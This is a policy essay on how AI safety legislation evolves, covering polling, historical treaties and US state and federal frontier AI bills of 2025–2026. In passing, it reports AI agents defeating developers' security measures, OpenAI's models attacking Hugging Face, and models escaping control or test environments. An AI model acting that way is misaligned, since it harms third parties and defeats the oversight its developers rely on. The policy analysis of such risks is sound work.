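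Voters seem less willing to settle for voluntary measures. In the same poll, 65% preferred a required government review of the most capable models and 22% a voluntary one. Voters also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, 62% to 24%. An experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that people generally preferred government rules to self-regulation, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

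Distrust of the industry may make its promises less reassuring. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of respondents said AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another third didn't know enough to say. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI.

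These answers suggest that the laws passed so far have not satisfied the public. But many people may not have heard of these laws, so they could not have been reassured by them. The polls that compare options also show the weak one beside the strong one, which makes the difference obvious. This resembles the disclosure that removed crowding out in the carbon tax experiments, but voters seldom see such a clear comparison outside a survey.

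### From opinion to legislation

A fall in public support matters most when support is close to the level needed to pass a law. In experiment 3A, the default reduced support for the carbon tax from 61% to 43%, which would have changed the result of a referendum. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78% of voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. If a weak law reduced this support by the same 18 points, 60% would still be in favor.

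Those 78% had not been enough to get such standards through Congress, so a lack of public approval is probably not the main obstacle. The number of people who care enough to call a legislator or change their vote may matter more. Edelman's theory was about this kind of pressure. Someone reassured by a weak law might still tell a pollster that they want a strong one, but stop doing anything to get it. Most of these studies would miss that change because they measured approval. Werfel's finding that the checklist made people rank energy and the environment as lower priorities is closer to the effect Edelman described.

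Legislators may not notice shifts in opinion anyway. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators had no interest in learning what the public thought. Other political scientists have found that state politicians in both parties tend to think their constituents are more conservative than they really are. If legislators already underestimate demand for AI rules, a small decline in that demand may make no difference to them. A weak law could then do more damage by persuading legislators that the problem is under control than by reducing public support.

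In *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2019) studied how legislators react when people try to solve a problem outside the legislature. In 2016 they invited legislators in 48 states to take part, and 663 people responded, about a quarter of them staff. Each read a sample email from a constituent who wanted a $15 minimum wage. In one version, a campaign group was urging people to contact their representatives. In another, the group was urging them to boycott businesses that paid less, and the writer also asked the legislator for help.

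Legislators who read about the boycott were less willing to reply or to move toward the constituent's position. The estimated probability that a typical legislator would be at least somewhat likely to answer was 66%, compared with 79% for the other email. For sponsoring a bill, the probability was 15%, compared with 20%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two parties reacted differently. Republicans had an estimated 80% chance of being "very unlikely" to sponsor a bill after reading the boycott email, compared with 52% after the other email. Democrats were somewhat more inclined to sponsor a bill after reading about the boycott. Druckman and Valdes suggest that Republicans may have been content to leave the matter to the market, while Democrats may have wanted the government to keep control of it.

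If AI policy follows the same pattern, voluntary commitments would reduce support for legislation mainly among people who were already reluctant to regulate, and a stricter bill may need their votes. But unlike a boycott, a law earns legislators credit. That could encourage the sponsors of SB 53 or the RAISE Act to write a stronger law, or it could let their colleagues tell voters that they have already dealt with AI.

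Legislators also have limited time, and after passing an AI bill they may turn to housing or schools even if their views on AI haven't changed. A weak law can counter this by bringing the subject back regularly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both do this by having state officials recommend updates. The legislatures don't have to act on the recommendations, but they will receive them even if the public has stopped asking about AI.

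## Do weak laws grow stronger?

A weak law can lead to a stronger one, for example through regular recommendations from state officials. In a ratchet, each law makes a stricter successor easier to pass. The opposite is lock-in, where a weak law lasts for decades because nobody can gather enough support to replace it. Regulators and diplomats have experienced both.

### How a ratchet works

A first law can create an agency whose staff learn how the industry works. It can produce data that show where stricter rules are needed. It can also create firms, such as auditors, that make money from compliance and then lobby to keep and extend the law. In the next negotiation, legislators start from the existing law and argue about what to add instead of whether to regulate at all.

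The European Union's carbon market shows how much the data can matter. When it opened in 2005, governments gave companies emission permits based on rough estimates. A year later, the first verified figures showed that companies had more permits than they needed, and by 2007 the price of a permit fell almost to zero. The first phase did little to cut emissions, but the EU now knew what each plant emitted. From 2013, it set a single, shrinking cap for the whole union.

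*Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Jonas Meckling and colleagues, 2015) compares the politics of carbon prices and support for renewable energy. A carbon price imposes large costs on a few polluters and spreads its benefits over everyone, so the polluters fight it and hardly anyone defends it. Support for renewable energy brings large gains to a few companies at a small cost to each electricity customer, and those companies can later lobby for stricter climate laws. Most of the governments with a carbon price had first adopted guaranteed prices or quotas for renewable power.

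California set a renewable energy quota in 2002, four years before its main climate law. In 2010 oil companies funded a ballot measure to suspend that law until unemployment fell. Clean-energy investors helped pay for the campaign against the measure, and voters rejected it by about 62% to 38%.

The order of the policies does not prove that the first caused the second, because a government whose voters care about the climate may adopt both and start with the easier one.

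Michael Pahle and colleagues, in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), identified four barriers to stricter policy that an early policy can help lower: high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will do nothing. Germany's guaranteed prices helped make solar panels cheaper, which lowered the first barrier. California already had an experienced air pollution agency, and later linked its carbon market with Quebec's.

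By this reasoning, an AI disclosure law helps only if it removes whatever is blocking the next law. It could give a state the expertise it lacks, but it would do much less to ease the fear that Chinese developers will ignore the rules.

Companies can also defend a bad law because they benefit from it. The biofuel mandate created a large market for corn ethanol, and the mandate has grown even though its benefit to the climate is in doubt.

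### How a weak law gets locked in

A weak law can make a stronger one harder to pass by making the status quo more tolerable. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10. A governor most prefers a law of 4 and judges every other law by its distance from 4. With no law in force, the governor would accept anything up to 8, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is. Once a law of 4 is in force, the governor will veto any change. A legislature that wanted 8 could have got it by refusing to pass anything weaker, but after passing 4 it can no longer threaten to leave the governor with no law.

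The first law can make up for this if experience with it leads the governor to prefer stricter rules. If the governor's preferred level rises from 4 to 6, the governor will accept 8 again. In this model, the preferred level has to rise by half the first law's strictness for the legislature to win as strict a law as it could have without the first one.

The example assumes that the legislature knows the governor's limit and is willing to end up with no law. California's legislators passed SB 1047 without being sure of Newsom's limit, and he vetoed it.

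A weak law can also persist for less calculated reasons. Companies that have paid to comply with it may resist paying again, and legislators may move on to other subjects. How quickly a law can change also depends on who passed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that state legislatures can revise their AI laws often, but Congress seldom returns to a subject, so the same text would be more likely to go out of date as a federal law.

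### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The United States had proposed an almost complete phaseout, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. They settled on halving CFC use by the late 1990s, with ten extra years for developing countries. Under those terms, ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept increasing.

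The parties decided in London in 1990 to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the date to 1996.

The treaty had made this easy. It required a scientific and technical review at least every four years, starting in 1990. The parties could also speed up cuts to a listed chemical by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule bound every party without further ratification. Only adding new chemicals required a formal amendment.

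The chemical industry also changed sides. In 1987 there were few good substitutes for CFCs, but the treaty meant that anyone who developed them would have a market. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to profit from selling substitutes. Some electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs.

New science also played a part. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Governments might have tightened any ozone treaty after that report, but with an ordinary treaty they would have had to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify each change.

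### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, after about five years of negotiation. The law left some 62,000 chemicals on the market without requiring anyone to test them. EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without test results. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave enough protection.

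In 1989, after ten years of preparation, EPA banned most uses of asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would not be enough. If EPA could not ban asbestos under the act, it had little hope of banning less notorious chemicals. It restricted only a handful of existing chemicals in the act's first 40 years.

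Congress overhauled the law in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test, set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, and required EPA to make a safety finding before a new chemical could go on sale. By then several states had passed their own restrictions, the EU had a much stricter law, and chemical companies wanted a single national system. The companies accepted a stronger federal law partly because it limited future state restrictions.

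The 1976 act may not have backfired. It banned the toxic chemicals called PCBs, and nobody knows whether Congress would have passed a better law a few years later. But the act shows that giving an agency the power to make rules achieves little if courts strike the rules down.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating an end to all nuclear testing. They could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow to check for underground tests. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

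The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been the public's main fear, and the campaign against testing then lost much of its support. To win over the Senate, President Kennedy had promised the military an active underground testing program, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

In the treaty's preamble, the three original parties promised further talks on ending all tests, but set no deadline. Any amendment needed the consent of all three. In 1991 other countries tried to amend the treaty into a complete ban, but the United States and Britain blocked them. Negotiators finished a separate comprehensive treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because the United States and other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

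### Why only the ozone treaty was tightened quickly

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What negotiators conceded | A phaseout of CFCs | Testing of existing chemicals | A ban on underground tests |
| Who could tighten it | Two-thirds of the parties, if consensus failed | EPA within narrow limits, otherwise Congress | A majority that included all three original parties |
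| Required review | At least every four years | None for existing chemicals | None |
| Industry with a reason to want stricter rules | Makers of substitutes | Few, until states passed their own laws | None |
| Time until a major strengthening | 3 years | 40 years | 33 years to a complete ban on paper, still not in force |

The ozone treaty had every advantage at once, so three cases cannot show which one mattered most. Its voting rule would not have helped if two-thirds of the parties had opposed faster cuts, and the review would have changed little without substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. But the other two cases suggest that a preamble with good intentions and an agency with weak powers are not enough to make a weak law stronger.

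A review date seems to work best when the law changes automatically unless legislators act. When the 1965 cigarette act's ban on advertising rules was about to expire, Congress had to pass a second law. By contrast, nothing changes if California's legislators ignore the recommendations they receive under SB 53.

The state AI laws appear to have few of the ozone treaty's advantages. New York's oversight office can make some rules, while California has to amend its statute to strengthen it. No substitute for frontier models is about to make strict rules cheap to follow. But a small industry of evaluators and auditors now has a reason to want more testing, and some developers want the law to bind their rivals.

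### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that it built on the California and New York laws, and that legislators said the three states together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. The law adds a yearly independent audit, which DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between the three laws.

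Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including those in its own safety framework. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

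Illinois also kept several of SB 53's weaknesses, including the loose duty to describe how a developer "approaches" each risk, the narrow definition of a reportable theft and the limits on whistleblower protection. Copying another state's text saves work and makes compliance easier, but it also brings in concessions that nobody in the copying state had demanded.

These weaknesses limit the audit, because an auditor can find that a company followed its framework even if the framework promised almost nothing. The maximum fines are also no higher than New York's. In the earlier hypothetical, a $1 million fine was too small to stop a developer from skipping a promised test, even with an audit. A published report of the breach might deter the developer more than the fine would.

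Illinois's SB 315 is stricter than any earlier state law, but not stricter than the bills that failed. Audits under SB 1047 would have begun in 2026, while those under SB 315 begin in 2028. Even if weak laws are growing stronger, they have so far restored only part of what legislators gave up, at least two years late.

### How blocking a federal law helped the states

Shakeel Hashim argued in May 2026 that opponents of AI regulation had hurt themselves by preventing Congress from acting. Hashim said they had spent a year disrupting executive orders, pushing for sweeping preemption and stalling a federal framework, which left the states free to legislate. In this account, each stronger state law raised what safety advocates would demand in exchange for giving up those laws.

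A year earlier, advocates would have given up little by accepting a federal law that required only transparency, since no state had a frontier AI law in force. After Illinois passed SB 315, the same deal would have meant giving up independent audits, so Hashim thought Representative Jay Obernolte's offer of such a deal had become untenable. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state laws, said advocates had "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

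One clause in SB 315 fits this strategy. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The clause gives federal negotiators a written standard to measure any offer against, though it cannot stop Congress from overriding the state law.

The overhaul of the chemicals law partly supports Hashim's argument, because state restrictions helped persuade companies that they needed a stronger federal law. But the companies also got limits on future state action. As states demand more of AI companies, those companies gain more from preemption and may spend more to get it without offering audits in return. Hashim's argument holds only while advocates and their allies have enough votes to block preemption without audits. They did in 2025, when Congress rejected the ten-year moratorium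 and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Massachusetts

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill containing the proposal that divided OpenAI and Anthropic, which would require independent reviews every four months. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the bill goes further than the Illinois law by requiring these reviews in addition to a yearly audit. The reviews would assess how dangerous a company's models are, whatever its own rules say, while the Illinois audit checks whether the company has followed those rules. Massachusetts could not use the reviews' findings to halt development.

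*Senate No. 3224* (2026), a Massachusetts Senate amendment offered the day before the vote, sets out how the reviews would work. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, examine how far those models could automate AI research, and say publicly whether they disagreed with the company's own assessment of the risk. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, and could publish ratings of their work. Much of this would build an evaluation industry, which could later support stricter laws.

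Massachusetts had been moving in the other direction. An earlier bill by Senator Barry Finegold would have required a kill switch for the highest-risk models, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. CSIS found that another bill, S. 2630, left outside evaluation optional, as California and New York had.

OpenAI argues that the Massachusetts reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The company asked legislators to adopt something like the Illinois law instead.

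That request is evidence for both lock-in and a ratchet. OpenAI is using a weaker law to argue against a stronger one, but the law it now recommends includes yearly audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 only a year earlier.

The Massachusetts review requirement may still not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed a version of the economic development bill with no AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since July 30. They had not finished by December 3, and the bill dies if they don't agree before the session ends on January 5, 2027.

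### California returns to SB 53

California began to strengthen its own law within a year of passing it. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law to certify independent organizations that can check AI models for safety risks. AI safety groups supported SB 813, the bill on these organizations, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Certification does not require developers to hire these organizations, but it would make a future audit requirement easier to carry out.

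Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop tougher safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, released in November, include independent testing throughout a model's development, power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

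On December 7, a legislator introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. As set out in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would:

- place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers
- require companies to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally
- require reports of serious incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger
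- allow the state to issue emergency orders

Another new bill, SB 27, would go further by limiting the computing power developers could devote to AI research. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed both bills and wrote that SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable ideas a year earlier. Neither bill has passed, and negotiators may weaken them as they weakened SB 53.

### Did the early laws cause the later ones?

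Rising concern about AI could have produced the whole sequence. If each new danger makes voters and legislators more willing to regulate, later laws will be stricter even if the earlier ones have no effect on them.

There is good evidence that concern mattered. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as having set "baseline requirements", but also cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and cases of AI agents defeating their developers' security measures. Newsom rejected strict rules in 2024 and asked for some of them in 2026. SB 53 passed and a series of alarming incidents occurred in between, so we cannot tell from the change in his position which was responsible.

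The federal government offers a rough comparison with the states, since it had no frontier AI statute to build on, though its leaders were also hostile to regulation. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release after Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme. Concern changed the administration's position without an earlier law, but it did not produce a binding rule. The difference from the states may owe more to politics than to any tendency of weak laws to grow stronger.

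The Illinois House had passed SB 315 by the end of May, so the summer's incidents cannot explain it, though the alarm over Mythos might. Illinois and Massachusetts had no frontier AI laws of their own when they wrote the strictest proposals, so any ratchet there worked across state lines, with legislators treating California's and New York's laws as a starting point. The shared wording makes that plausible. It shows that the early laws shaped the text of SB 315, but Illinois might have legislated without them.

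SB 53 was supposed to give legislators evidence about where stricter rules were needed, and that part of the ratchet clearly failed. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models met the act's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents came from companies that chose to disclose them. California's first official summary of incidents will come too late to have prompted AB 1. Legislators still sought a stronger law despite the narrow definition that negotiators accepted in 2025, but only because they learned about the danger in other ways.

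Researchers could get a better answer by comparing how politically similar states with and without disclosure laws respond to the same incidents. If the states with disclosure laws adopt audit requirements sooner, the early laws probably helped. If both groups adopt them at the same pace, concern about AI is the more likely cause. This comparison will be hard to make for several years because only three frontier AI laws have passed so far and legislators in every state read one another's bills.

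## What do the US federal AI bills of 2026 show?

State legislators were free to copy and strengthen one another's AI laws because Congress had twice declined to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Bullock notes that the bill would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. Some senators tried to save the ban by weakening it, first tying it to federal broadband money, then proposing to cut it to five years and exempt child safety laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In December, opponents kept a similar measure out of the annual defense bill.

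The moratorium is easy to judge on AI safety, because the public would have lost state protections and gained no federal ones. The ten-year ban would have blocked three measures that states soon adopted. California enacted SB 53 within three months of the Senate vote, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois required audits the next July.

In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for it. Whether such a trade makes the public safer depends on how good the federal rules are and what the states would otherwise have done.

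### Four proposals in five months

The first offer came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had wanted more oversight of AI. Their 269-page discussion draft was called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, would have licensed outside auditors. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

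On July 23 the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish information about the model, even if they have no revenue. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending must also publish a safety framework and be audited every year. The largest developers, probably about five companies, must also hire a licensed evaluator to assess them continuously.

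In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating their own bill. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company could not lighten this duty of care by promising less in its framework, as it can with the duties in SB 53.

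The fourth text is a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which had been circulating it in Congress before Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill with outside evaluation, a narrow power to block models and preemption of some state laws.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft |
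|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer duties | Safety framework, incident reports, audits | Similar, but increasing with size | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes | Outside evaluation, security measures |
| Standards for evaluators | Federal license | Federal license to assess the largest developers | Not settled | Registration, with no license |
| Power to block a model | None | Commerce Department can suspend it for up to 90 days at a time | Government can block a release, subject to court challenge | Commerce Department must ask a court |
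| Power to update rules | Broad | Partial | Not known | None over standards for evaluators or models |
| Preemption | State laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | State rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | State AI laws, scope not known | Much like FRONTIER, plus state orders to suspend a model |
| Status | Replaced by FRONTIER | Introduced but not passed | Stalled in September without a published text | Anthropic promised revisions |

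The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the draft it replaced. Its sponsors shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, added the power to suspend a model and reduced what states would give up. They introduced it soon after it became public that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Seven weeks of comments and this alarming incident strengthened the bill, whereas negotiation weakened SB 53 in its final weeks.

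### Bullock's case for the June draft

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI made public so far, but thought that if it passed as written, its preemption clause would do more harm than its federal rules would do good.

The argument for the rules is that AI could pose serious threats to national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and governments may then need to regulate it in complicated ways. Only the federal government has the money, expertise and legal authority for that, and it can't build a capable regulator in a few months. Even modest duties would therefore be useful now, because officials would learn how to enforce them before they needed stronger ones.

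The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks, so a federal regulator could have rejected one as cursory as xAI's. A comparison of the draft's duties with those in the laws of California, New York and Illinois doesn't show this benefit, because the draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

The power would have had an effect only if the regulator chose to use it. Bullock acknowledged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little concern about AI safety, but thought that a neglected law could still be valuable because the powers would be available if a later incident changed officials' minds. The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for the center and written its role into law, so an administration could no longer change its mission without Congress.

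Bullock found two large gaps in the draft federal rules. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, and state laws already protected them in that case. An employee who reported a serious but legal danger would have had no new protection. The draft also let the government punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but it was unclear what would happen if the developer ignored the auditor's findings.

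These gaps reduced the draft's benefits without making anyone less safe than before. The harm Bullock feared would come from preemption.

### What "specifically regulating" might cover

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It would have left in place laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws, and rules on activities after deployment.

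No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock placed it between two familiar phrases, "relating to" and "expressly". A federal law that overrides state laws "relating to" a subject overrides almost any state law connected with that subject. The CAN-SPAM Act overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can start by checking whether a state law mentions commercial email. Under the June draft, Bullock expected judges to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording.

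A 2012 Supreme Court case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, shows the difference. Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. The state argued that this was a rule about sales, but the Court held that it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Otherwise, any state could have avoided the federal law by rewriting its slaughter rules as sales bans.

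The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. Suppose a state forbids companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law is written as a rule about deployment, but a court may decide that it regulates development if a company can comply only by retraining its model.

Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, a California law requiring summaries of training data, and the law that replaced Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. State laws on children's use of chatbots, such as Idaho's, might or might not survive. The draft contained no child safety rules to replace them.

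The sponsors may have intended something narrower. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois were being "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Bullock thought exchanging those three laws for stronger federal versions would be very reasonable, and expected most AI safety advocates to support such a deal or at least stop opposing it. Much of the dispute was therefore about wording that the sponsors could fix.

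Better wording would not solve every problem. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that companies keep changing models after release, through updates and fine-tuning, so development and deployment overlap. The more they overlap, the more a clause about development can affect state laws about use.

### Three years without new state laws

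Bullock was less worried about the laws that the draft would cancel than about those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. SB 53 and its successors were meant as foundations. As AI becomes more dangerous, states will probably pass laws that had no chance in 2026. They have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

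An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the ban matters. Suppose existing state laws prevent 3 units of harm a year, and a federal law that replaces them would prevent 6, or 18 over three years. The harm that state laws would have prevented in that time depends on how quickly the states would have strengthened them.

| Yearly improvement in state laws | Harm prevented by states in three years | Harm prevented by states in six years |
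|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 18 |
| 1 unit | 12 | 33 |
| 2 units | 15 | 48 |
| 4 units | 21 | 78 |
| Federal law, for comparison | 18 | 36 |

The federal law is twice as good as the state laws on the day it passes, but it stays the same while they would have improved. With a three-year ban, the federal law backfires only if state laws would have improved by more than 3 units a year. With a six-year ban, the threshold drops to 1.2 units a year.

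Federal rules can improve too. If the Commerce Department tightened its rules enough to prevent 1 more unit each year, the three-year total would rise to 21. State laws would then have to improve by more than 4 units a year for the federal law to backfire. A regulator's power to update rules can therefore offset some of what preemption takes away. The June draft gave the Commerce Department broad power of this kind, though Lutnick might not have used it.

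The three-year limit also gave Congress a reason to revisit the subject, as the expiry date in the first cigarette act had. When the ban expired, states could act again, and companies that wanted uniform rules would need a new federal law. But Congress could extend the ban, and three years may be a long time if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Bullock feared that passing the draft might lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later.

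The best evidence for Bullock's forecast is that three states passed frontier AI laws in the year after the moratorium failed, and each law added something to the previous one. States may not keep up that pace, since governors can veto bills and companies are spending heavily to stop them.

### What the FRONTIER Act fixed

The FRONTIER Act comes close to the exchange that Bullock called reasonable. It regulates transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and overrides state rules on those subjects. States could still protect children, regulate companies that deploy AI, and decide which AI systems to buy. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

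In one important respect, the bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace, because it would restore early warnings that negotiators removed from them. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to model weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone had been hurt. They would also have to report losing control of a model, even if it did no damage. An escape from a test environment would probably count, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

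It could still leave the public worse protected than existing laws. Some supporters asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Without that change, companies could stop following Illinois's audit rules before the Commerce Department had licensed anyone to do the federal audits. The gap might last only a year or two, but the most dangerous models could appear during that time.

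A successful lawsuit could make the gap last much longer. Companies might challenge the disclosure duties as a violation of free speech. The bill doesn't make preemption depend on those duties, so if a court struck them down, states might still be unable to replace them. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that ends preemption on any subject where a court has struck down the federal rules.

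The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which may leave the department too little room to adapt. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models, and states could no longer cover them with their own reporting rules.

The new bill drops some useful parts of the June draft. It has no whistleblower protections, although employees could report incidents through its confidential channel. It also provides no money for the office that would run the system, and that office could not order a company to hand over documents about an incident. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the bill a mixed review overall.

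### Evaluators who compete for customers

All three published texts would have outside evaluators check AI developers, but they differ on who can be an evaluator. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. The department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

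The argument depends on who chooses the evaluator. Suppose two evaluators charge the same fee. The strict one finds a serious fault in four out of ten evaluations, and the lenient one in one out of ten. If each fault costs the developer $5 million to fix, hiring the strict evaluator costs $1.5 million more on average. Developers that care only about cost will hire the lenient one, and the strict one will have to relax its standards or lose business.

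Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay an evaluator, but the payment could not depend on the result. Illinois's law has a similar rule. These rules prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator the next year. An evaluator that wants to keep its customers has to consider that risk even if its fee is fixed.

A developer might still choose a strict evaluator because it wants to find dangerous faults or impress its customers. It might also worry that a court would hold it liable if a disaster followed a careless evaluation. Bullock thinks this uncertain threat of liability would eventually be the only thing discouraging developers from hiring rubber-stamp auditors under the Illinois law.

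Licensing gives evaluators a stronger reason to be careful, because an evaluator that approves dangerous models could lose its license and all its customers. The June draft would have required rules on conflicts of interest, minimum standards for audits, and procedures for revoking licenses. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether evaluators remained independent of the companies they assess.

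The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found good evidence of the problem in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, and many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

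The experiment suggests that licenses may not be enough, because developers would still choose their evaluators under all three federal texts. California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators instead. An AI evaluation is also harder to check than a measurement of chimney smoke, because two honest evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic's draft would preempt Illinois's audit law, which requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and to follow accepted standards. If the federal evaluations were less thorough than those audits, the public would be worse protected than under the laws already passed. A lenient evaluation would probably still be better than no audit, unless officials or customers trusted it too much.

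### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

Critics objected most strongly to how Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to seek a federal court order instead of issuing its own, and persuade the court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

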